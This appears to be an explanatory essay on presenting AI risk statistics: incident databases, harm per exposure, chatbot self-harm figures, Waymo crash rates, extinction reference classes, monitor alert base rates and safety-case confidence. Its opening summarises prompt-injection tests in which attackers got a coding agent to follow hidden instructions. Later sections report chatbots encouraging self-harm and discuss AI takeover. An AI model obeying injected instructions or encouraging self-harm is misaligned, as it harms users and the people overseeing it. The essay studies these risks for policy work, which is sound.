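> A skilled and persistent attacker could probably get this coding agent to follow hidden instructions. With safeguards on, an automated attacker succeeded in 11 of 40 test scenarios when it had 200 attempts at each, although only about 4 in 1,000 attempts worked. A stronger attacker succeeded in all 40. Both had trained on these scenarios, an advantage real attackers would lack. We do not know how many people will try to attack the agent. We recommend that the agent ask a person for approval before it does anything irreversible.

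The judgment in the opening sentence isn't from the card, and someone who gives more weight to the attackers' training could defend a milder one. The recommendation also depends on what the agent reads. Leaving it out would be hard to justify for an agent that works with public web pages, but a company whose agent sees only its own code might reasonably decide that the approvals aren't worth the time.

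## Incident statistics

Regulators also look at incident counts, which come from ordinary use and not from tests. A count depends on exposure and on how often each use does harm, but also on how much of the harm people report:

$$\text{recorded incidents} = \text{exposure} \times \text{harm per use} \times \text{share of harms recorded}$$

Investment fraud shows how much the share of victims who complain can matter. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) reports that the FBI received about 48,000 complaints about investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025. It also cites older surveys in which only about 4.8% of consumer fraud victims complained to a government body or a similar organization. If that share had risen to 7.3%, complaints would have increased by about half without any increase in fraud. The role of AI is even less clear,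 because about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned it but the FBI had not published a section on AI in earlier years.

### How an incident reaches a database

Most public statistics on AI harm are based on news reports. Volunteers submit articles to the AI Incident Database, and editors review them. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to sort news articles automatically. By mid-2026 the database held 1,460 incidents and the monitor 9,218, so the choice of source can change the count sixfold.

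Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that an incident must pass to enter a public database. The last column gives examples of what each stage is likely to filter out:

| Stage | What has to happen | What tends to drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone can notice the harm | Slow harms spread thinly over many people |
| Attribution | Someone recognizes that AI played a part | Subtle errors, such as a biased credit score |
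| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | Harms in unregulated sectors that keep few records |
| Disclosure and reporting | The record reaches someone who reports it | Cases that companies or governments keep quiet |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | Stories outside the English-language press |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | Harms that build up without a single event |

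The losses multiply across the six stages. If each stage lets through half the cases of one harm, fewer than 2% reach the database. If each stage lets through 90% of the cases of another harm, 53% do. The database would then show 34 times as many cases of the second harm, even if both were equally common. An American chatbot's shocking answer that goes viral is close to the second kind. A credit-scoring model that penalizes certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English is close to the first, and might never produce an entry.

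The people who run and supply a database also affect its totals. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that seven contributor names, one of them "Anonymous", accounted for over 70% of the 657 incidents in the AI Incident Database in May 2024. The outlets that supplied the most articles were all British or American. By 2026, 123 named contributors had submitted material, but most of them seem to submit whatever they happen to read. If a few volunteers are too busy to submit reports one month, the total could fall even though just as many incidents occurred.

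Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, warn that sampling bias heavily affects the same database's statistics. The companies involved rarely supply the missing information. Of the 962 incidents they studied, only 48 had a response on record, such as a statement from the developer.

Percentages calculated from a database have the same weakness as counts. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 499 incidents and found that most of them harmed people other than the user. But a fake video of a politician makes the news more easily than bad advice to one user, so the true balance could be quite different. Li and colleagues say that their data probably don't reflect how often each harm happens.

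Incident databases can count some harms twice, even if they miss most of them. The OECD's software groups articles within a four-day window, so it may count a death and the lawsuit it led to as separate incidents. It also picks up articles that describe a general pattern rather than a particular event.

### Separating harm from exposure

Epidemiologists are used to this problem, because they seldom see every case of a disease and often don't know how many people were exposed to it. Mengesha and colleagues adapt epidemiological methods to judge whether a type of AI harm got worse between two periods, usually consecutive years.

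The analyst begins with a question that names the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count and the timeframe. An example is "Of the conversations each year in which users ask a chatbot how to make a weapon, in how many does it give usable instructions?" Writing the question first fixes the denominator before anyone has seen which denominator gives the more convenient answer.

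Next, the analyst estimates the total harm and the exposure separately for each period, using the best evidence available:

| Tier | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the figure from an authoritative source | Crash reports that companies must file |
| 2 | Combine partial sources | User numbers multiplied by a survey result |
| 3 | Ask experts for a plausible range | No usable public figures exist |
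| 4 | Abstain | Experts disagree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100 |

Incident databases mostly serve as a minimum in this scheme, since the true harm can't be lower than what someone has already recorded. The analyst then divides harm by exposure. The result is only as trustworthy as the weaker of the two estimates, and its direction determines the category:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
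|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating: act urgently | Concentrating: protect those still exposed |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating: keep monitoring | Receding: continue the current approach |

A question is unclassifiable if the data can't establish both directions, as happened with cyberattacks on large financial firms. In one company's annual data, confirmed breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Most records didn't give the firm's size, and nobody knew how many attacks had failed.

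A source that misses most cases can still measure growth accurately if it captures the same share each year. If it captures 1% of cases in both years, its totals are far too low but its growth rate is right. The growth rate is wrong if the share changes, as it might when journalists become more interested in a subject.

### Chatbots and self-harm

The paper's main example is conversations in which people in the United States seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Such a conversation counts as a risk event if the chatbot encourages these or fails to discourage them. The periods are 2024 and 2025.

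Matching entries in the OECD database rose from 8 to 77, but removing duplicates and articles about general patterns left one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025. Entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 to 12. A language model estimated that those 12 entries described between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, almost all from two entries about broad patterns. One of these was a statement by OpenAI about its own users.

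Mengesha and colleagues therefore built their main estimate from figures on use, in three steps:

1. They estimated how many Americans use chatbots each week from ChatGPT's worldwide user numbers, its share of chatbot traffic and the share of its users who are in the United States (about 18%). The estimate rises from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. They assumed that 0.15% of these users have a relevant conversation each week, which is OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT.
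3. They assumed that chatbots responded badly in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, in 20% in August and September, and in 8% from October, as OpenAI released improved models.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Harmful responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Harmful responses per 100 conversations | 60 | 33 | Down by 44% |

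The category is "mitigating" because harm per conversation fell while exposure rose. But the estimated total grew by 1.6 million, which the word "mitigating" could easily obscure. Mengesha and colleagues warn that readers should always see the category next to the estimates it is based on.

The 4 million figure is much less reliable than the direction of the trend. The rates of bad responses in the third step are based on test results in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to make its models fail, and cautioned that the error rates don't represent normal traffic. If chatbots responded badly in 6% of ordinary conversations at first, and improved in the same proportion, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000, and the trend would be the same.

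The trend is also uncertain because the estimate applies OpenAI's 0.15% figure, published in October 2025, to both years and to every company's chatbots. The tripling of exposure therefore reflects only growth in the number of users. The estimate would miss any change in how readily people confide in a chatbot, and any difference on services such as Character.AI, which is popular with teenagers.

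Comparing whole years also hides changes within 2025. Under the same assumptions and with steady growth in users, the estimate is roughly 600,000 harmful responses in July and 100,000 in October, compared with a monthly average of 200,000 in 2024. A regulator deciding what to do next would want to know that, on these figures, the problem was worse in 2025 as a whole but had fallen below its 2024 level by the end of the year.

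To account for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues assumed that each harm estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of two, and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. Their simulation gave a weight of 59% to "mitigating", 32% to "unclassifiable" and 10% to "escalating". Repeating the calculation shows that harm per conversation falls in about 82% of the simulated cases. The framework then moves some of that weight to "unclassifiable" because harm per conversation does not change in the same direction in every case. The 59% is therefore not the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation, though it is easy to mistake for it.

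### What 0.15% of users means

OpenAI said that around 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people.

| Form | What it conveys | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% of weekly users | Few users have such conversations | A tiny share of a huge group is still a great many people |
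| 1.2 million people a week | How many people in possible crisis the chatbot has to respond to | More than 99.8% of users had no such conversation that week |

As with the crime statistics, a briefing should give both: "about 15 in every 10,000 weekly users, or 1.2 million people".

Even together, the two forms don't show how well the chatbot responded or whether its users are more likely to be suicidal than other people. They also can't be turned into a yearly figure. The total for a year could be anywhere from 1.2 million people, if the same people had these conversations every week, to about 62 million, if different people did so each week.

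Reports can also easily misstate the reference class. *ChatGPT*, the German technology site heise's report on the announcement, gave the figure as 0.15% of conversations rather than of users. Many people have several conversations a week, so the two shares could be quite different. OpenAI's figure for messages was 0.05%, which included both explicit and implicit signs.

False positives could also inflate the 0.15%, as they did for the judge scoring responses from ordinary use. OpenAI acknowledges the difficulty in a footnote but didn't publish its detection system's error rates with the figure. If the system wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 users and OpenAI didn't correct for it, those errors would account for about two thirds of the 0.15%.

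### Driverless cars

The mile is an obvious unit of exposure for driverless cars, and analysts can compare the results with those of human drivers. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 relevant crash reports in the United States in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that miles driven rose from 57 million to 187 million, so the rate of reports fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 per million miles. This time "mitigating" got a weight of 91%.

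That may be too confident, because some of the fall in the rate could come from companies no longer having to report minor scrapes. In June 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, raised the damage threshold for reporting a crash.

The most detailed figures come from Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026:

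| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| With an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| With a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The first row means that Waymo's cars were in about 180 crashes with injuries, while human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance in the same places. Without the miles driven, 180 crashes would sound like a serious safety problem.

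Waymo produced this analysis itself, although it publishes the data and has described its methods in peer-reviewed papers. It raised the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that never reach the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage would fall to about 74%. The human figures also include drunk and distracted drivers, and the comparison excludes freeways and includes almost no driving in snow.

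Waymo also warns that an outsider could easily compare a company's crash rate with the wrong human benchmark. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company's rate counts its own vehicles, so it should be compared with 3.3. Comparing it with 1.9 would make human drivers look over 40% safer than they are.

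*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), supports Waymo's main conclusion. The researchers started with 1,692 reports that companies filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They excluded cases that happened off public roads, while a person was driving, or without a real crash, and two that had no usable description. They judged that a reasonable person might have reported 159 of the remaining 736 to the police.

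Sixty-four of those 159 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, which had driven about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% below the human rate of 4.06. Judging what a reasonable person would report is subjective, but Teoh and colleagues counted doubtful cases against the driverless cars. Nearly half of the 64 cars were empty, which helps explain why injuries were even rarer than crashes.

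Even this check relies on Waymo's own mileage figures. Cruise, a competitor that has since stopped operating driverless cars, had 41 crashes of the same kind, but Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a rate for it. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that companies must report crashes but not mileage.

### What the reporting laws collect

The new laws on AI incidents have the same gap. This is how Mengesha and colleagues summarized them in May 2026:

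| Law | Who reports | What they report | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, and providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks | Serious incidents | No duty to combine or publish reports |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control | No public disclosure required |
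| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control | No public disclosure required |

None of these duties, as described, covers the number of users or uses, so a regulator could receive every required report and still be unable to calculate a rate. The thresholds are also so high that most of the harms in this section would go unreported in California and New York.

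The EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models could also help, because they require companies to collect and analyze data on their systems after release. That data could include usage, but the rules don't specify how to measure it, so one company might count users and another might count conversations.

Incident reports can help explain why an incident happened, which a rate can't do. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that a draft of the EU code asked for the chain of events behind an incident and its root causes. They want developers to keep agents' activity logs for investigators. Investigators can use a log to work out why an agent deleted someone's files, but to estimate how often that happens, they also need a count of all the agent's tasks.

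Insurers may collect denominators for incident rates before regulators do, because they need them to set prices. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that insurers work with developers to track how much each customer uses AI, and that governments make companies disclose severe incidents.

### An incident table, rewritten

A regulator's annual report might present the two examples like this:

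| Incidents | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and self-harm | 8 | 77 | +863% |
| Driverless car crashes | 537 | 1,021 | +90% |

Both rows suggest that AI is quickly becoming more dangerous, and the first seems far more urgent. A better version would show what the numbers count and what they should be divided by:

| | Chatbots and self-harm | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded, 2024 to 2025 | 1 to 3 individual cases in news reports; the true number is probably much higher | 537 to 1,021 crash reports |
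| Exposure | About 4 million to 12 million relevant conversations | About 57 million to 187 million miles |
| Harm per exposure | Probably fell, perhaps by almost half | Fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 reports per million miles |
| Total harm | Probably rose over the year, but may have been falling by the end of it | Reports nearly doubled |
| Main doubts | Response rates come from deliberately hard tests; one company's figures stand in for all | Reporting rules changed in June 2025; part of the 2025 mileage is extrapolated |
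| Comparison | None available | Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers |

The new table deliberately omits the estimate of 4 million harmful responses because it would be the least reliable number on the page and the most likely to be quoted. The regulator could get a better estimate by asking each chatbot company how many conversations per million it detects as being about self-harm and, in a random sample of those conversations, what share clinicians judge to have gone badly.

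## Risks whose base rate is unknown

Natural frequencies start from a count, such as 10 women in 1,000 or 100 conversations in a million. Many AI risks have no such count, because the harm is new, is very rare or has never happened. A base rate for one of these risks has to come from a reference class of similar events. The reference-class problem is that two sensible choices of class can give very different rates. Gigerenzer faced this problem before his HIV test, but the groups he belonged to at least had measured infection rates.

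### Two base rates for human extinction

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, looked for base rates for the risk that AI more capable than people will wipe out humanity. One candidate class is other threats that people have proposed as causes of extinction, such as asteroids, supernovae and biological weapons. Another is species that have had to live alongside a newly arrived and far more intelligent one, as large animals did when humans reached their continents. These are the fifty-year averages:

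| | Known extinction threats | Species facing a more intelligent one |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate of extinction | 0.005% (about 5 in 100,000) | 6.7% (about 6,700 in 100,000) |
| Reason to use it | Humans are hard to wipe out, whatever the cause | Most arguments that AI is dangerous are about its intelligence |
| Reason to doubt it | An AI could do harm on purpose, and an asteroid can't | Animals may die out for reasons that don't apply to AI |

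The second rate is more than 1,200 times the first. Even within a class, the method of averaging changes the estimate. A geometric mean, which gives less weight to a few very high rates, lowers the second rate from 6.7% to 0.5%.

Critics complain that estimating risk from reference classes ends in "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that the classes still show which comparison a high or low estimate depends on. That is a good reason to print the reference class beside the estimate.

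Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reject all such reference classes. They argue that animal extinctions and past accidents carry no information about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that choosing a class always takes some judgment. For car accidents, the choice might change an estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate, but an estimate that could change by a factor of 1,200 is useless for setting a budget.

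### One test result, several base rates

A company that is unsure of the base rate can show what its test results would mean at each plausible one. The conversation monitor flags 90% of harmful conversations and 1% of harmless ones. Per million conversations, that gives:

| Harmful conversations | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Alerts to read per real one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
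| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% | 12 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 112 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% | About 1,100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% | About 11,000 |

The share of real alerts varies about five-thousandfold, but some conclusions hold in every row. Most alerts are false, so the company shouldn't suspend a user based on an alert alone. The monitor will produce between 10,000 and 19,000 alerts per million conversations, which is precise enough to plan how many reviewers to hire.

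The table doesn't show whether reading the alerts is worth the money. Suppose that reading one costs $2 and that the company would pay up to $1,000 to find a harmful conversation. It can afford to read up to 500 alerts for each harmful conversation it finds, so the reviews are worthwhile if more than about 1 in 45,000 conversations is harmful. The company therefore only needs to know whether the base rate is above or below that threshold.

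Reviewers can often estimate an unknown base rate by reading a sample of the monitor's alerts. If 1 in 10,000 conversations is harmful, reading 1,500 alerts, at a cost of $3,000, should turn up about 13 real ones. If reviewers find none, the base rate is probably below 1 in 45,000, assuming that the monitor's false positive and false negative rates are right.

A report to the board could put the range like this:

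> We do not know how common harmful conversations are. Of every 10,000 alerts, about 4,800 are real if 1 in 100 conversations is harmful, about 90 if 1 in 10,000 is, and about 1 if 1 in 1,000,000 is. Most alerts are false in all three cases, so a person will read each alert before we act on it.

Some readers will probably take the middle figure for the company's best guess. If it isn't, the report should say so.

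### Whether ranges cost trust

A company might worry that admitting to such a wide range will make it look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this fear in five experiments. In the first, 1,122 people read about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower". These are their average ratings on a seven-point scale:

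| | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure and sentence | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Across the first four experiments, the range reduced trust in the number by about 0.15 standard deviations, and the sentence reduced it by 0.55. In the third experiment, a range without a central figure also lowered trust. The fifth experiment took place on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers of a real article answered questions about an unemployment rate of 3.9%. Those who also saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" trusted the number and the statisticians about as much as those who did not.

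*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same among 10,519 people in 12 countries who read about COVID-19. The paper also reports a British study that included forecasts, which are closer to most AI risks than current statistics are. Participants trusted a forecast of 591 deaths a day no less when it came with a range of 371 to 1,081.

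These results are reassuring about trust, but readers may have paid little attention to the ranges. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, people's sense of how uncertain the number was did not reliably change. In the British study by Kerr and colleagues, people who saw a range thought the number no more uncertain than people who saw none did.

The widest range in any of these experiments was 17,000 to 215,000, a factor of about 13. Someone who skims past a range that wide could also mistake a five-thousandfold range for an ordinary margin of error. A writer can reduce this danger by stating which decisions the range leaves open, though nobody tested that in these experiments.

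### How readers interpret "unlikely"

Many official reports express probabilities in words instead of numbers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, gives each of its terms a numerical meaning. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 people what probability the IPCC's authors meant in 13 sentences, some slightly altered. About 40% of participants saw the numerical range beside each term. The others saw only the words, though half of these could look up the IPCC's definitions.

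| Term | IPCC's meaning | Median answer, words only | Median answer, words and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Several of the "unlikely" sentences contained double negatives, which probably made them harder to interpret, although Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term. A follow-up study, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014), found the same drift toward 50% in 24 countries. Adding numbers to the verbal terms helped again. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reports that most of the more than 11,000 volunteers took "very likely" to mean around 70%.

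This drift makes rare harms seem more probable than the writer intended. Verbal scales also lack words to distinguish between rare harms of different frequencies. The IPCC's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%, so it would describe both a harm found in 1 of 200 conversations and one found in 1 of 1,000,000.

Organizations also define the same words differently. "Very unlikely" means under 10% to the IPCC but 5% to 20% in the American intelligence guidelines used in an experiment in *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019).

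Professionals also disagree about what probability words mean. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one took it to mean that 8 of 100 slopes would avalanche. This may be because even a 10% chance of triggering an avalanche seems high to someone who knows how rarely it happens. If so, the meaning of "likely" depends on a base rate that the reader may not know.

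More and more readers will get these words from a chatbot's summary of a report. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine language models lists of 100 probability estimates for events such as floods and cancer. The models chose one of seven terms, mostly taken from the IPCC, for how likely the event was, and one of another seven for how certain the prediction was. The main score, from 0 to 1, measured how well the order of a model's terms matched the order of the numbers, with a penalty for terms it never used.

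OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood but only 0.37 on uncertainty. No other model reached 0.80 on likelihood or 0.40 on uncertainty. Most models described nearly every prediction as "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain". GPT-5.4 scored 0.57 on a different measure of uncertainty. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues compared the likelihood words with reference values from experts, all nine models tended to overstate the likelihood, though GPT-5.4 did so by only about one percentage point.

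Seven of the nine models tested were small or budget versions, and OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5.4, so the scores are probably out of date. The lowest probability in the test was around 5%, far above the rates that matter for most AI harms. Even a model that chose the IPCC's words perfectly would pass on terms that people misread. It is safer to ask a chatbot to keep the numbers in its summary.

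### What "3 in 100" means for a one-off event

Probability estimates for harms that have never happened usually come from expert judgment. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and tried to persuade one another. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with training and good records in forecasting. A quarter of the AI experts said 0.25% or less, and a quarter said 12% or more.

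The experts' median estimate would be "3 in 100" if written as a frequency. But there is only one human species, so there is no group of 100 in which to count 3 cases. Narayanan and Kapoor call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". An icon array with 3 of its 100 squares filled in would make the estimate look as if it came from counted cases.

The usual reply is that the number is a degree of belief. An expert who says 3% is as confident of extinction as of drawing a red ball from a bag with 3 red balls and 97 white ones. Hickman (2024), in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, defends such numbers because they are clearer than phrases like "very unlikely" and because people can revise them as evidence comes in. Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, imagines someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million. This person thinks there is a 1% chance that a cyberattack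 will shut down the American power grid, and would raise the estimate of AI risk to one in a thousand if that happened.

These beliefs contradict each other. A 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the person's overall estimate. This slip in the example supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have caught it if the person had said "negligible" and "worrying" instead of giving numbers.

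Consistent beliefs can still be wrong, so it also matters whether a forecaster has been right before. A weather forecaster who says "10% chance of rain" on 100 different days should see rain on about 10 of them. We can check this even if each day is unique, because the cases we count are forecasts. Hickman points out that Metaculus users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on February 11, 2022, while some news outlets were predicting that it wouldn't happen. Russia invaded on February 24. But this is one success, chosen after the outcome was known, and the question was resolved within weeks.

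A good record on such questions is little help with very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one of them never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the two disagree about only 1% of events. On a standard scoring rule, their average scores differ by roughly 0.01², or 0.0001. Luck moves the average score over N forecasts by about

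$$\sqrt{0.1/N}$$

which is 0.0003 after a million forecasts, still larger than the difference. It would take around a hundred million to show reliably which forecaster is better. Someone who says 1% when the truth is one in a million could therefore have an excellent record.

Although no human has seen a catastrophic asteroid impact, scientists can estimate the base rate by extrapolating from the thousands of small ones they have observed. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that people who start from different assumptions about asteroids end up agreeing once they have enough data, but may not agree about some unprecedented catastrophes. Few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds.

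When a risk's base rate is unknown, it is better to write "We judge the probability to be about 3%" than "3 in 100". The frequency format has no advantage here, because there is no test result to combine the 3% with. The writer should also state whose judgment it is and how far others disagree.

### Confidence in a safety case

Developers may also have to tell executives how confident they are that a system is safe. A safety case is a structured argument for a claim such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to put a number on confidence in one. They took a small part of the argument with seven components, all of which had to hold. If the components are independent, 95% confidence in the whole requires about 99.3% confidence in each:

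$$0.993^7 \approx 0.95$$

At 90% confidence in each component, overall confidence falls to 48%. A full safety case has many more components, so Barrett and colleagues expect the calculated confidence to be very low in practice, perhaps close to zero. They think the calculation is more useful for comparing versions of an argument than for producing a figure to trust.

They recommend giving executives and regulators a diagram that rates the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the agreement among outside reviewers and the numerical confidence, with a short plain-language explanation. An executive who sees strong evidence but low confidence will at least know what to ask about. They also want developers to define "unacceptable risk", for example as more than a stated chance of losing more than a stated sum, because otherwise two directors could approve the same safety case while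 accepting very different risks.

Their advice on framing is more debatable. They prefer "a 10% chance that it happens" to "a 90% chance that it doesn't", because the second wording can encourage people to take risks. Giving both numbers would better serve a regulator who has to weigh benefits as well as harms.

Barrett and colleagues also suggest graphs that show how probable different levels of harm are, but acknowledge that they couldn't get the figures for one from their analysis. A smooth curve drawn from guesses would look far more certain than it is. The team advises developers to test any visual in a randomized trial with its intended readers. This is sensible because little research has involved executives.

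### Acting without a base rate

People who worry most about severe AI risks fear that governments will demand a base rate before they act, which would come too late to prevent a catastrophe. Hickman argues that a speculative case for a large risk can matter more to a decision than a solid case for a tiny one, such as extinction by asteroid. Forecasting can help officials identify warning signs and agree in advance how to respond.

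Narayanan and Kapoor accept that evidence may come too late, but they worry more about governments acting on unfounded probability estimates. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people means 80 million expected deaths, enough to justify almost any restriction. If the true chance is 0.01%, the expected toll is 800,000. Officials may also not know how to interpret such estimates. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her own 15% estimate of AI doom as optimistic. Vivid scenarios without numbers could also distort priorities if ministers, like the Dutch councilors, think a detailed story more likely than a general one.

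The two sides disagree partly about who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom, and say governments should prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible. But they also predict that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Hickman fairly asks by how much, since their claim is also a forecast. A policy chosen because it helps even if the risk is negligible could also be far too weak if the risk is high.

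As with the monitor, it helps to work out how high the probability would have to be for each measure to be worth its cost. Suppose, with made-up figures, that an AI-enabled cyberattack on a power grid would cost $100 billion, and that forecasts of its yearly probability run from 0.1% to 10%:

| Measure | Yearly cost | Effect on the probability | Worth its cost if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
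| Incident reporting | $1 million | Cuts it by a tenth | 0.01% |
| Limits on releasing models | $1 billion | Cuts it by half | 2% |

Incident reporting pays for itself even at the lowest forecast, so waiting for a base rate would be a mistake. The limits on releases depend on which forecasters are right, and there the demand for better evidence is reasonable. A government might still pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster it couldn't recover from, which would lower both thresholds. Its advisers could tell the minister:

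> No attack of this kind has happened, so we have no rate to report. Forecasters' estimates of the chance in any one year range from 0.1% to 10%, and we cannot tell which is right. We recommend incident reporting, which is worth its cost anywhere in that range. Limits on releasing models are worth their cost only if the chance is above about 2%, or if you are willing to pay extra to avoid the worst case.
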